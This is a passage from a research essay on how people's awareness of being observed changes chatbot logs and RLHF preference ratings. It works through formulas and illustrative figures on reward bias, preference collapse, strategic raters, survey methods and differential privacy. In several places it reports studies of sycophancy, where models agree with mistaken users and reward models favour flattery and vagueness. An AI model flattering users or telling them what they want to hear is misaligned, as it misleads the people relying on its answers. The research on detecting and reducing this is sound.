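Shame was a possible explanation, so the researchers tested for it with a list experiment. They gave some participants a list of innocuous statements and asked only how many were true. Others received the same list plus a statement about using AI. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who had used AI, without revealing any individual's answer. If people had been hiding their AI use, this estimate should have been much higher than the share who reported it when asked directly. The estimate was 14.2%, which was not significantly different from that share.

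Forgetting is a better explanation. The 408 donors had each completed about 1,750 studies on average over up to three years, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of those studies. Someone who pasted one quiz question into ChatGPT in 2024 may not remember it or may not think it counts. Only 13.5% of the donors had used AI on at least 2% of their studies, which is close to the survey's results. People may have taken "have you ever" to mean "do you", though the study can't confirm this. Classifier errors could also have inflated the 68%, since one mistake among 1,750 studies would put an honest worker in the wrong group.

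Sehgal and colleagues collected only ChatGPT histories, so their data leaves out other chatbot conversations, even though 76.5% of donors used another AI service more than once a month. The histories show what ChatGPT wrote but not what the donor finally submitted.

A gap between survey answers and chat logs can't be used to measure how much people hide, because people misremember or want to look good when they answer surveys, and logs leave out whatever they deleted, disguised or took elsewhere. The two sources can also agree and both be wrong if the same shame affects both, as when a man keeps his gambling out of his chats and denies it in a questionnaire.

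### What a comparison between collections can establish

One could try to measure the observation effect by comparing a collection whose users knew about it in advance with one whose users didn't. *Bowling with ChatGPT* comes close to this by comparing 300 WildChat users with the 300 donors to its own dataset, InVivoGPT. Donors had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met those conditions, and the researchers chose their 300 at random from that group.

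The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, about 418 per person in WildChat and 461 in InVivoGPT. But the WildChat conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges over 0.4 hours, while the donated InVivoGPT conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges over 16.6 hours. Guarded users might be expected to have short conversations and abandon them quickly.

Several other differences between the two datasets would also produce these patterns. WildChat's users came to a third-party site for free access, perhaps to get one task done, and only about one in 3,000 stayed for months. InVivoGPT's donors used OpenAI's own product, where they could return to saved conversations later, and some of them talked to it aloud. The model also changed. After GPT‑4o arrived, the share of conversations in which donors took up a suggestion from the chatbot rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and those conversations grew longer.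 A chatbot that keeps offering to do more will get longer conversations whether its users are candid or cautious.

Such differences can easily exceed any plausible observation effect. Personal use of Claude changes by nearly 15 percentage points between weekdays and weekends, even though the product and policies stay the same. A researcher would have to rule out differences in platform, date, model and users before attributing even a five-point difference between WildChat and another collection to consent. *Bowling with ChatGPT* matched people on how much they write, which accounts for only some of the differences between users.

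Comparing collections of chat logs is more useful for showing that a behavior occurs than for explaining why it is more common in one collection than another. Passport numbers in public logs show that prior consent doesn't stop everyone from disclosing dangerous details, however unusual those users were in other ways. People also raise intimate subjects both when they have agreed to publication beforehand and when they have no idea that researchers will ask for their conversations, so neither condition is necessary. But if one collection contained twice as many conversations about abortion as another, the logs alone wouldn't show whether the second group was more afraid, older, or using a model that refused to discuss it.

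## How shifted data changes what a model learns

Nobody has measured how much observation changes the conversations and ratings that train a commercial chatbot. Researchers can still assume an effect size and work out what a model would learn from the altered data, but the numbers would only be illustrative. Recent research has tested several steps between a biased rating and a changed model, though usually with a bias other than observation.

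### Subjects that go missing

Let $s_k$ be the share of conversations that would concern topic $k$ if nobody held anything back, and let $w_k$ be the chance that someone writes such a conversation and that it stays in the dataset. The topic's share of the log is then

$$\tilde{s}_k = \frac{s_k\,w_k}{\sum_j s_j\,w_j}.$$

Dividing by the sum makes the logged shares add up to 100% again. Suppose debt would come up in 10% of conversations, but 40% of those go missing and no other topic loses any. For every 100 conversations, the log contains six about debt and 90 about other topics. Debt's share falls to 6/96, or 6.25%, while the combined share of other topics rises from 90% to 93.75%, even though nobody discussed them more.

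For a large provider, 6.25% of the log is still a great many conversations about debt. The loss hurts more in narrow subjects. When people prefer one of two replies with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated reward difference from $n$ independent comparisons is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

A 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.20, just small enough to distinguish that preference from an even split by the usual statistical standard. With 60 comparisons, the standard error rises to 0.26, and the preference could easily be due to chance.

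The remaining conversations probably aren't typical, so collecting more of them may not solve that problem. In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey of RLHF, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and reply. Comparing two replies gives evidence about a feature's weight only if the feature differs between them. For example, telling a drinker to stop tonight is reasonable advice for a light drinker but dangerous for a heavy one. If every heavy drinker in the log claims to have a glass or two, no comparison contains evidence that the amount matters. The reward model may then score that advice just as highly for someone who admits to drinking a bottle a night. More labels from equally guarded users would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct them.

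Reward models may also rely on superficial features when the feedback contains little information about what people prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some of them. When half the labels were swapped, they contained no information about which reply people preferred, yet the correlation between the models' scores and reply length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Wu studied noisy labels, not scarce ones, but a topic with very few comparisons also gives the reward model little to learn from.

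The next stage of training can make thin coverage a bigger problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model may start to produce replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model has to extrapolate to score these replies, and it has less data to extrapolate from on subjects that few people raised.

Engineers can adjust the proportions of a dataset, as Meta does, to bring debt back up to 10% of the data. This gives extra weight to people who were willing to discuss their debts, but it doesn't recover data from people who weren't.

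### Ratings that favour the creditable reply

Observation can also change the ratings on subjects that the log covers well. To describe this, let $c(x, A)$ be how creditable it looks to choose reply $A$ to prompt $x$. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses a similar idea for survey questions, where the desirable answer is the one that presents a person favourably, for example as tolerant or compassionate. Let $a$ be the rater's awareness of an observer, from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

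$$P_a(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) + a\,\big[c(x,A) - c(x,B)\big]\Big).$$

If choosing either reply would reflect equally well on the user, the last term is zero and awareness of being observed makes no difference. This is probably the case for two pasta recipes or two ways of sorting a list. It is less likely for the woman whose brother wants a third gambling loan, because choosing the blunt refusal might make her look cold.

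Suppose that 60% of raters choose the candid reply when nobody is observing them, which is a difference of 0.41 on the logit scale the formula uses. If full awareness of being observed lowers that difference by 0.6, it becomes −0.19, and only 45% choose the candid reply. Most raters now choose the other reply, although they find the candid one as useful as before.

If only half the raters are aware, the average is about 52.6%, and the candid reply still wins. It loses its majority once about 67% are aware:

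$$f = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.60 - 0.4515} \approx 0.67.$$

A shift of 0.6 is large compared with the effects in most observation research. It corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.8. The two reviews of the Hawthorne effect found average odds ratios of 1.17 and 1.41, which would reduce the 60% to 56% and 52%. The hand-hygiene study in Taiwan implies an odds ratio of about 2.9, which would reduce it to 34%. None of those studies involved choosing between two replies, so they give only a sense of scale.

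The same shift of 0.6 would reduce a 95% preference only to about 91%. Observation therefore changes more labels when opinion is close to evenly divided, and Wu's results suggest that these comparisons matter most to the reward model. The reward signal nearly disappeared when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, but it stayed largely intact when Wu swapped those on the 30% with the largest.

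A company would struggle to notice the shift. If every rater is equally aware, the scores

$$\tilde{r}(x,A) = r(x,A) + a\,c(x,A)$$

predict the observed choices perfectly. No quantity of labels can then separate what people prefer from what they are comfortable being seen to prefer, because both sets of scores fit their own circumstances equally well and the company has data from only one. Checking the reward model against fresh labels from the same raters wouldn't help, since those labels contain the same shift.

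Differences in awareness would help only if the company knew which users were aware. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that users with different tastes cannot be sorted into groups, nor a separate reward estimated for each group, when the users are unlabelled and may each supply only one comparison. The same obstacle applies to separating users who imagine a reader from users who don't.

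Hiring more raters doesn't remove a shift that they all share, and it may add less information than a company expects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where working conditions create a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. Those raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Reward models can learn biases from their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict human preferences favoured length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery more than people did, partly because of biases in the training data. If raters chose answers that a supervisor couldn't fault, we would expect the models to favour vague replies. But raters might also mistake vague answers for balanced ones, and the research didn't test whether being observed contributed to the bias.

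### From a small majority to a near-constant behaviour

Once the reward model has learned a slight preference, training can turn it into something the language model does almost every time. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. A small $\lambda$ lets training pursue the reward harder. The table continues the illustrative example and assumes that the starting model gives each of the two replies half the time.

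| Penalty $\lambda$ | Candid replies if no raters are aware | If half are aware | If all are aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 60% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 74% | 13% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 89% | 2% |

With a penalty of 1, the model produces each kind of reply as often as the raters prefer it. With a penalty of 0.1, making every rater aware of being observed cuts the model's share of candid replies from 98% to 13%, although it changes only about 15 in every 100 labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a general rule that changing the fitted reward difference by $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of one reply against the other by $\exp(\Delta r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. In this example, the reward difference shifts by −0.6, which cuts the odds of the candid reply about 400-fold.

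*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which 51% of people prefer one reply and training maximises the reward without any penalty. The model then gives that reply every time, even though 49% prefer another. The paper calls this preference collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates it as a theorem. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward is itself what causes the collapse, and the penalty only counteracts it.

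The penalty also biases the model towards its earlier behaviour. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing it with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the model's replies match the split the reward model predicts. On two small language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. This method would prevent the drop from 45% to 13% in the example, but the target would still be 45%, not the 60% who prefer the candid reply in private.

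Training doesn't always make a model's replies less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too much and too little variety. But it also cites evidence that training on preferences reduces variety, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' liking for conventional replies.

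The closest test of the path from a biased reward to changed behaviour concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that for any behaviour a reply either shows or doesn't, the idealised training changes its frequency by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ for replies with and without it, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. The behaviour becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way, so biased ratings have most influence where the model was undecided.

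Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, and agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

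This is good evidence that a small tilt in the reward predicts which way behaviour moves. The mathematical account of how the tilt enters the reward assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. The researchers suggest that raters may favour replies that feel supportive or face-saving, but they didn't vary who was watching the raters.

Developers who monitor only the reward could miss the damage. Wu used reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 replies. When half the labels were swapped, a reward model trained on clean labels scored the chosen replies no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more candidates.

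### Raters who push on purpose

Raters who want to steer the model pose a somewhat different problem, which researchers have studied mostly through theory. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that two published methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something no rater cares about.

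Making training strategyproof, so that raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, can produce a worse model. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best possible model in the worst case, unless one makes further assumptions. The proof draws on a classic result about voting, which implies that a fully strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead accept approximate strategyproofness and take the median of the raters' estimated preferences. One person's exaggeration moves a median much less than it moves an average. Their guarantee depends on each rater's comparisons covering the whole range of replies, and someone who clicks a thumbs-up once a month doesn't provide that coverage.

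*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that some simple rules for combining people's preferences do make answering honestly the best strategy. One rule holds a separate vote on each question the model will face and counts only which option each person supports, so exaggerating gains nothing. Another adopts the preferences of one person chosen at random.

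Both papers assume that people misreport to get a model that serves them better, but people can also change their feedback when they won't benefit from the model. Participants in the ultimatum games gave up money to teach an AI that nobody in the study would face, and a rater who picks the respectable reply to satisfy a supervisor may never use the model. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't change a rater's wish to look good.

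### What dilutes the effect

Human ratings are only one influence on a chatbot's behaviour. In the candid-reply example, if half the labels came from people who all knew they were being observed and half from a source that reproduced their private choices, the candid reply would keep its majority, with 52.6% of the labels. How much this dilution helps depends on whether such a source exists.

Many developers use a language model instead of a person to compare replies. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for this kind of feedback, because it need not inherit raters' biases. An AI judge has no manager to please or spouse who might open the chat. But if its developers tuned it on ratings from people who did, it will reproduce the shifted 45% rather than 60%, and adding its labels to the human ones will not reduce the shift.

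AI judges can also have a social-desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small open models on six labelling tasks, including hate speech, stance and irony. The models repeatedly erred in three ways: they were too lenient, overcorrected, or fell back on a neutral label. These errors don't all bias labels in the same direction, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge will offset human caution. Larger judges may do better.

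Wu also found that when an experimenter pressed an AI judge to abandon the reply it had chosen, the median model of 13 did so 91% of the time. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The result matters less for training pipelines, where normally no one argues with the judge, than for people who use an AI judge interactively to check their own ratings.

Written specifications of how a model should behave can weaken the effect more directly. If the rules require the model to give a clear recommendation when someone describes a dangerous plan, they may decide the case of the gambling brother before embarrassment can affect the feedback. Raters who know the rules will also think that following them reflects well on them, so in the formula, being observed pushes their ratings towards what the company wrote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends policy-specific guidelines for cases where being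 helpful conflicts with being harmless. Such guidelines help only if they are specific enough to decide the case. "Be honest but kind" would leave the rater to guess what a supervisor thinks kindness requires.

Specifications can make up for some missing conversations. A company can write a rule about alcohol withdrawal even if few users mention it, and have a model generate practice conversations on the subject. But someone must first realise that people need help with it, and logs are one of the main ways companies find that out.

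Tasks with checkable answers largely avoid rater bias. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on such a check favours bad answers, the fault lies in the check's design. But these rewards reduce the effect of observation mainly in tasks such as coding, where it was small anyway because few people were embarrassed about their code. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less central as checkable rewards and synthetic data spread, but argue that human preferences still play a central part in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

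### Which preferences should count

These calculations all treat the private choice as the true preference and any departure from it as an error. One reason is that an audience gives people a motive unrelated to the quality of a reply. Democracies have secret ballots partly because voters whose votes are visible may choose what their employer or neighbours want.

Others would answer that people privately choose many things they don't endorse. Someone who expects to explain a choice may think about what they can defend, and so express a value they actually hold. Legislators usually vote on the record for a related reason. For example, many users reward flattery when they rate their own chats. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match what they already believe.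 Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, a supervised rater who didn't write the prompt could be a better guide than the user alone.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. He doesn't discuss whether they should be observed, but the roles lead to different answers:

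- A rater who extends the designers' judgement is supposed to set private taste aside. Supervision that makes the rater conform is doing its job.
- A rater who provides evidence of what people like is in the position of someone answering a poll. Here the pull of an audience is plainly an error.
- A rater with authority is deciding how the system should behave, which is a public act. Scrutiny seems appropriate, provided the people who scrutinise don't also dictate the decision.

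Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and, in practice, the company agrees to be bound by them. Users who happen to click a thumbs-up meet neither condition, so their ratings are at best evidence.

The ultimatum-game experiments fit the case for endorsed values better than most, since players gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. Coyne suggests that wording such as "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" invites raters to exercise authority, and telling players that they are training an AI may have a similar effect. The players' decisions are useful to a company that wants to know what offers an AI ought to make, but misleading if it wants to predict which offers people will accept.

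Even so, calling these considered values would go too far. The players' choices in later experiments looked more intuitive than deliberate. Their rejections of low offers persisted for a few days, but one game can't show whether those rejections would pass the other tests that Ghafouri and colleagues set for a genuine preference, such as staying the same when the wording changes.

Self-censorship is much harder to defend as an expression of values. The nurse who hides her profession when she asks about drinking is protecting her job, not expressing a preference for a chatbot that knows less about nurses. She would probably mention her profession if her licensing board could never see it. Likewise, nothing suggests that people who stopped reading Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the Snowden leaks had decided the articles were worthless. The missing data also harm other people, since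 the next nurse who asks gets advice from a model trained on few examples like hers.

In some cases, though, people may endorse the way being observed changes their behavior. A man who deletes a cruel message about a colleague because someone might read it may later be glad he didn't send it. The researcher who logged his own speech might also have welcomed making fewer dark jokes, though his switch to an unlogged app suggests otherwise. A reasonable test is whether people would stand by the change if the observer disappeared and they knew what a model would learn from it. Many of the ultimatum players apparently would, but the nurse would not.

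Ratings fall between these cases. The woman's label reflects her values if she chooses the patient reply because she thinks that is how one should treat a brother, but it reflects a fear of being judged if she chooses it because a stranger might think her cold.

Even if people agreed on which choices count, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that standard RLHF largely avoids this question by pooling everyone's comparisons. In the illustrative example, 60% of raters prefer the candid reply in private and 45% still choose it when observed, but a model trained with a penalty of 0.1 gives that reply only 13% of the time.

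## Measuring and correcting the effect

Chatbot companies are well placed to measure the observation effect because they can change what users know about who reads their chats and then compare what those users write. Outside researchers must rely on small experiments, events such as court rulings, or surveys that protect the people who answer.

### A trial with truthful notices

A company could assign accounts at random to four groups:

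| | No added notice | Notice beside the message box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | The usual screen | "Staff may read some chats to improve the service" |
| Stricter terms | The usual screen, although staff read chats only in emergencies | "Staff will read this chat only if software detects a serious danger" |

Each notice is true for the people who see it. Among users on ordinary terms, comparing those who see the notice with those who don't gives the effect of a reminder that staff may be reading. The same comparison among users on stricter terms gives the effect of learning that staff almost certainly aren't. A company could vary retention in the same way, for example by keeping some users' chats for 30 days and others' for a year. But shorter retention also deletes people's old chats sooner, which may change how they use the service for reasons unrelated to privacy.

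The company would compare how often people raise subjects chosen in advance, such as debt or drinking, and how many names, dates and amounts they include. It would also count ratings, temporary chats, deletions and closed accounts. The totals should cover every account in a group, including those that people stop using. Suppose 1,000 users without a notice have 10,000 conversations, 200 of them about debt, while 1,000 users with a notice have 9,000, 180 of them about debt. Debt makes up 2% of conversations in both groups, but the notice has reduced the number of conversations about it by a tenth.

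Under the stricter terms, the company promises not to read people's chats, but it has to learn what they wrote to measure the effect. Software could count the subjects and details people mention and report only the totals, but the company would have to disclose this too, so even the most private group would know about some observation.

Small effects require large trials. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.9% in a topic's share of conversations, a company would need about 300,000 independent conversations per group. Differences in how much people write are easier to study. The experiment by Cox and colleagues would have needed about 190 people per group, three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-word gap in length between users' replies to the forgetful chatbot and their replies to the one that remembered.

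Many users will ignore the notice, which dilutes its effect. If 20% of users read it and the whole group brings up debt 1% less often, those readers brought it up about 5% less often, assuming they would otherwise have done so as often as everyone else. Asking people afterwards what they believed helps to interpret such results. Cox and colleagues, for example, asked participants to choose among descriptions of their chatbot's memory, including a "not sure" option.

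A trial like this can't show what people would write in complete privacy, because users in every group bring their own suspicions about being observed. It also can't show whether they are telling the truth. To test that, researchers could adapt the method of the survey that checked graduates' answers against university records. They could recruit patients who agree to share their pharmacy records, have them ask a chatbot about a new medicine, and compare the drugs they mention with the drugs in their records.

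### Hidden purposes and false promises

People who know that a study is about privacy may become more careful, so researchers often hide that purpose until the end. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* did this with students who were handling invented documents. *Power of Words* (2025) examined whether a chatbot's way of talking could draw out private information. It warned participants that chatting might expose such information, but didn't tell them until afterwards that the experiment encouraged them to reveal it. It then offered to delete their data.

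A false promise of privacy is worse than a hidden purpose, because people rely on the promise when they decide what to reveal. Cox and colleagues came close to making such a promise. Their forgetful chatbot said it would not remember what participants shared, but the researchers logged every message to fix technical problems and count words. The danger was small, because an ethics board had approved the study and the researchers didn't read the messages. Still, someone who described a painful break-up because they expected the conversation to disappear had left a record of it.

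A commercial provider that lied to users in this way to see what they would confess could seriously harm them. A court might demand the chats before the provider had explained the deception, and explaining it later would not make the chats private again. The lie would also damage later research, because users who learned of it would have little reason to believe the company's next notice.

### Before and after a ruling or a new law

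Outside events can take the place of a trial if researchers have a comparison group that the event didn't affect. Let $y_1$ be the outcome in the affected group and $y_0$ the outcome in the comparison group. The estimated effect is

$$\left(y_1^{\text{after}} - y_1^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(y_0^{\text{after}} - y_0^{\text{before}}\right).$$

Suppose that in the months after the *Heppner* ruling of February 2026, legal questions fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of American conversations and from 3.0% to 2.9% of British ones. The estimated effect of the ruling would be a fall of 0.2 percentage points. This assumes that the share of legal questions would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether the two shares moved together in earlier months. A new model released in both countries on the same day should have little effect on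 this comparison, but it could invalidate a simple before-and-after study of American users.

News of a ruling also spreads gradually and across borders. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) explained *Heppner* to readers of an Indian legal news site in late July, more than five months after the decision. If British users had also heard about the ruling, the comparison would understate its effect. The ruling may also have prompted people to ask chatbots whether their chats could end up in court. Legal questions could then increase even while people revealed less about their own cases, so researchers would need to count the personal details people share as well as the topics they raise.

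A state law could provide a cleaner test. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes A5607, a bill that would restrict companies' use of chat logs for training, advertising and profiling, and would generally bar them from keeping logs for more than two years. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November. If it passed, researchers could compare New Jersey with Pennsylvania and see whether users reacted when the vote made the news or when the rules took effect. But they would be measuring the effect of the whole law, including strict liability for harm to users, which might make the chatbots themselves more cautious.

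### Reweighting the conversations that remain

A company that knows how much is missing can give the remaining conversations extra weight. In the earlier example, debt would have come up in ten of every 100 conversations, but four of the ten disappeared. If the company knew that 60% of debt conversations remained, it could count each remaining one $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times. The six would then count as ten, and debt would return to its true share of 10%.

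This weighting corrects the total but assumes that the six remaining conversations resemble the four missing ones. If all four missing conversations were about gambling debts and none of the six were, the weighted data would represent ten conversations about mortgages and credit cards and still include nothing about gambling. Weighting can't help when no conversations of a given kind survive. When very few survive, a single unusual user can dominate the result. If one conversation in 50 remains, for example, the company must count it 50 times.

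The survival rate can't be calculated from chat logs alone. A trial can measure the ratio between two groups, which is enough to correct for the effect of a notice but not for the caution that both groups share. A company could also use a trial with raters to correct labels. If the candid reply wins 60% of comparisons when raters feel unobserved and 45% when they feel observed, the company can estimate the observation term from the difference and remove it from the reward model's scores. The correction would need separate estimates for different subjects.

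### Asking without learning who said what

Surveys could help estimate how often people censor themselves, but those who hide things from a chatbot may hide them from a survey as well. *Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, gives each person deniability. Suppose researchers ask people whether they have ever lied to a chatbot about their drinking. Each person consults a random device, such as a spinner, that the researchers never see. It tells them to answer truthfully with probability $p = 0.75$ and to give the opposite answer otherwise.

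If a share $\pi$ of people have lied, the share who say yes is

$$\lambda = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\lambda - (1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

If 40% say yes, the true share who lied to the chatbot is $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.5 = 30\%$. Someone who says yes has only a 56% chance of having lied, so a yes is weak evidence against any one person.

The cost is a less precise estimate. With $n$ people, its sampling variance is

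$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n\,(2p-1)^2} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{0.25\,n} = \frac{0.96}{n},$$

compared with $0.30 \times 0.70/n = 0.21/n$ if everyone answered a direct question honestly. That is about 4.6 times as large. A survey of 1,000 people would have a standard error of 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4. This may be a good bargain, because if a quarter of the guilty denied it when asked directly, the answer would be 7.5 points too low however many people took part.

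The method works only if people follow the spinner. If 10% of respondents said no whatever it showed, the share saying yes would fall from 40% to 36%, and the formula would give 22% instead of 30%.

List experiments, which hide a sensitive statement among harmless ones, don't need the spinner, but the harmless statements add noise. If the number of statements each person counts as true has a standard deviation of about 1, the estimate from a survey with 1,000 people in each group has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the effects discussed so far.

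Evidence on whether indirect questions work is mixed. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested them after a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi, where they could compare survey estimates with the official count. Direct questions greatly understated the vote against the measure, while randomised response and a list experiment came much closer. But Leslie John and colleagues found in a series of experiments that randomised response could produce lower estimates than direct questions, apparently because people feared that an innocent answer would look like a confession. Sehgal and colleagues' list experiment on AI use also suggests that anonymity can't help people report something they have forgotten.

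### Flipping preference labels on purpose

Software can randomly reverse some labels, so raters don't have to follow instructions. Suppose an app keeps each preference label with probability 0.75 and otherwise reverses it before sending it to the company. If 60% of raters prefer the candid reply, $0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$ of the labels the company receives will favour that reply. As with random guessing, the same reply stays ahead, except by chance in a small sample. The company knows how often the app reverses labels, so it can work back to 60%. The shift that observation causes is much harder to undo because the company doesn't know its size.

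This is a simple form of differential privacy, the technique OpenAI uses to protect its published totals. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it for preference labels as a limit on how much the company can learn from the label it receives. If $y$ and $y'$ are the two possible true labels and $z$ is the label the company receives, then

$$P(z \mid y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(z \mid y').$$

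A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Keeping the label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ satisfies the condition, and a probability of 0.75 corresponds to $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A supervisor who thought a rater equally likely to have chosen either reply could be at most 75% sure after seeing the label. But the protection weakens as labels accumulate. Each label can up to triple the odds a supervisor gives to a rater holding a particular political view, so ten labels that all reflected that view could multiply those odds by almost 60,000.

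The protection also depends on where the flipping happens. In the local version, a person's device alters the data before sending it. In the central version, an organisation holds the true data and adds noise to what it publishes. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) explain in *Models Matter* that hackers, employees and courts could obtain true medical records under the central version but only altered ones under the local version. A rater who fears a supervisor therefore needs the local version.

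Recent work suggests that models can learn from such labels without much loss. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested how often the trained model favoured the reply people had preferred in comparisons it hadn't seen, where guessing would score 50%. A Llama model with three billion parameters scored 66.2% with ordinary training. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which leaves about 73% of labels unflipped, it scored 62.7% with plain flipping and 64.9% with their method, PrivDPO. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, these scores fell to 59.0% and 61.1%. The researchers ran most tests once, and repeated trials varied by about one point, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps.

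Plain flipping does worse because the model treats the false labels as real preferences. PrivDPO adjusts the size of each training step so that, on average, the false labels cancel out. Jiang and colleagues apply it to true labels that the company already holds, to protect them from someone who examines the trained model. That wouldn't reassure a rater who is worried about a supervisor. But by their algebra, the training steps would be exactly the same if the rater's device flipped the label first and the company never saw the original, so the method could protect raters from the company as well.

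Protecting only the label does little for users whose question is the sensitive part. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer near San Francisco who asks about switching drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease, a description few people fit. Their method protects the question, both replies and the label together by adding noise while the reward model is trained. The trained reward model then chooses among replies from the original language model, a step that needs no further noise. In tests on a small model, the method outperformed earlier ones at the same level of privacy. The noise limits what someone can learn from the trained system, but the company still has the engineer's question.

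### Reducing what anyone can read

Randomly changing the text of conversations would make most of them useless, so protecting the text means limiting who can read it and for how long. Deleting chats sooner limits what a court or a hacker can obtain later, but it doesn't stop staff from reading a chat in its first week. The two-year limit in New Jersey's bill A5607 would matter mainly for services that keep chats longer, such as the one that stores them for five years if users agree to training. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) helped write the model bill for A5607 and argues that it combines strong privacy safeguards with a way for injured users to sue.

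Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* that members of the US Congress have proposed a narrower measure, a ban on selling the health and location data that people enter into AI systems. All five providers that Christakis compared already promise not to sell users' data. A ban would give those promises the force of law but wouldn't stop staff from reading chats.

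Companies can also restrict analysts to totals. Systems like Clio do this after the company has collected the conversations, but a phone could classify each chat itself and report only a randomised yes or no to a question such as whether the chat concerned debt. Apple and Google have used local differential privacy, which randomises data on the device in this way, to collect statistics from their browsers. Rare subjects require many more reports. If a subject comes up in 2% of chats, sending the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite otherwise makes the variance about 39 times as large. Matching the precision of 100,000 ordinary reports would then take nearly four million, which a large provider could collect.

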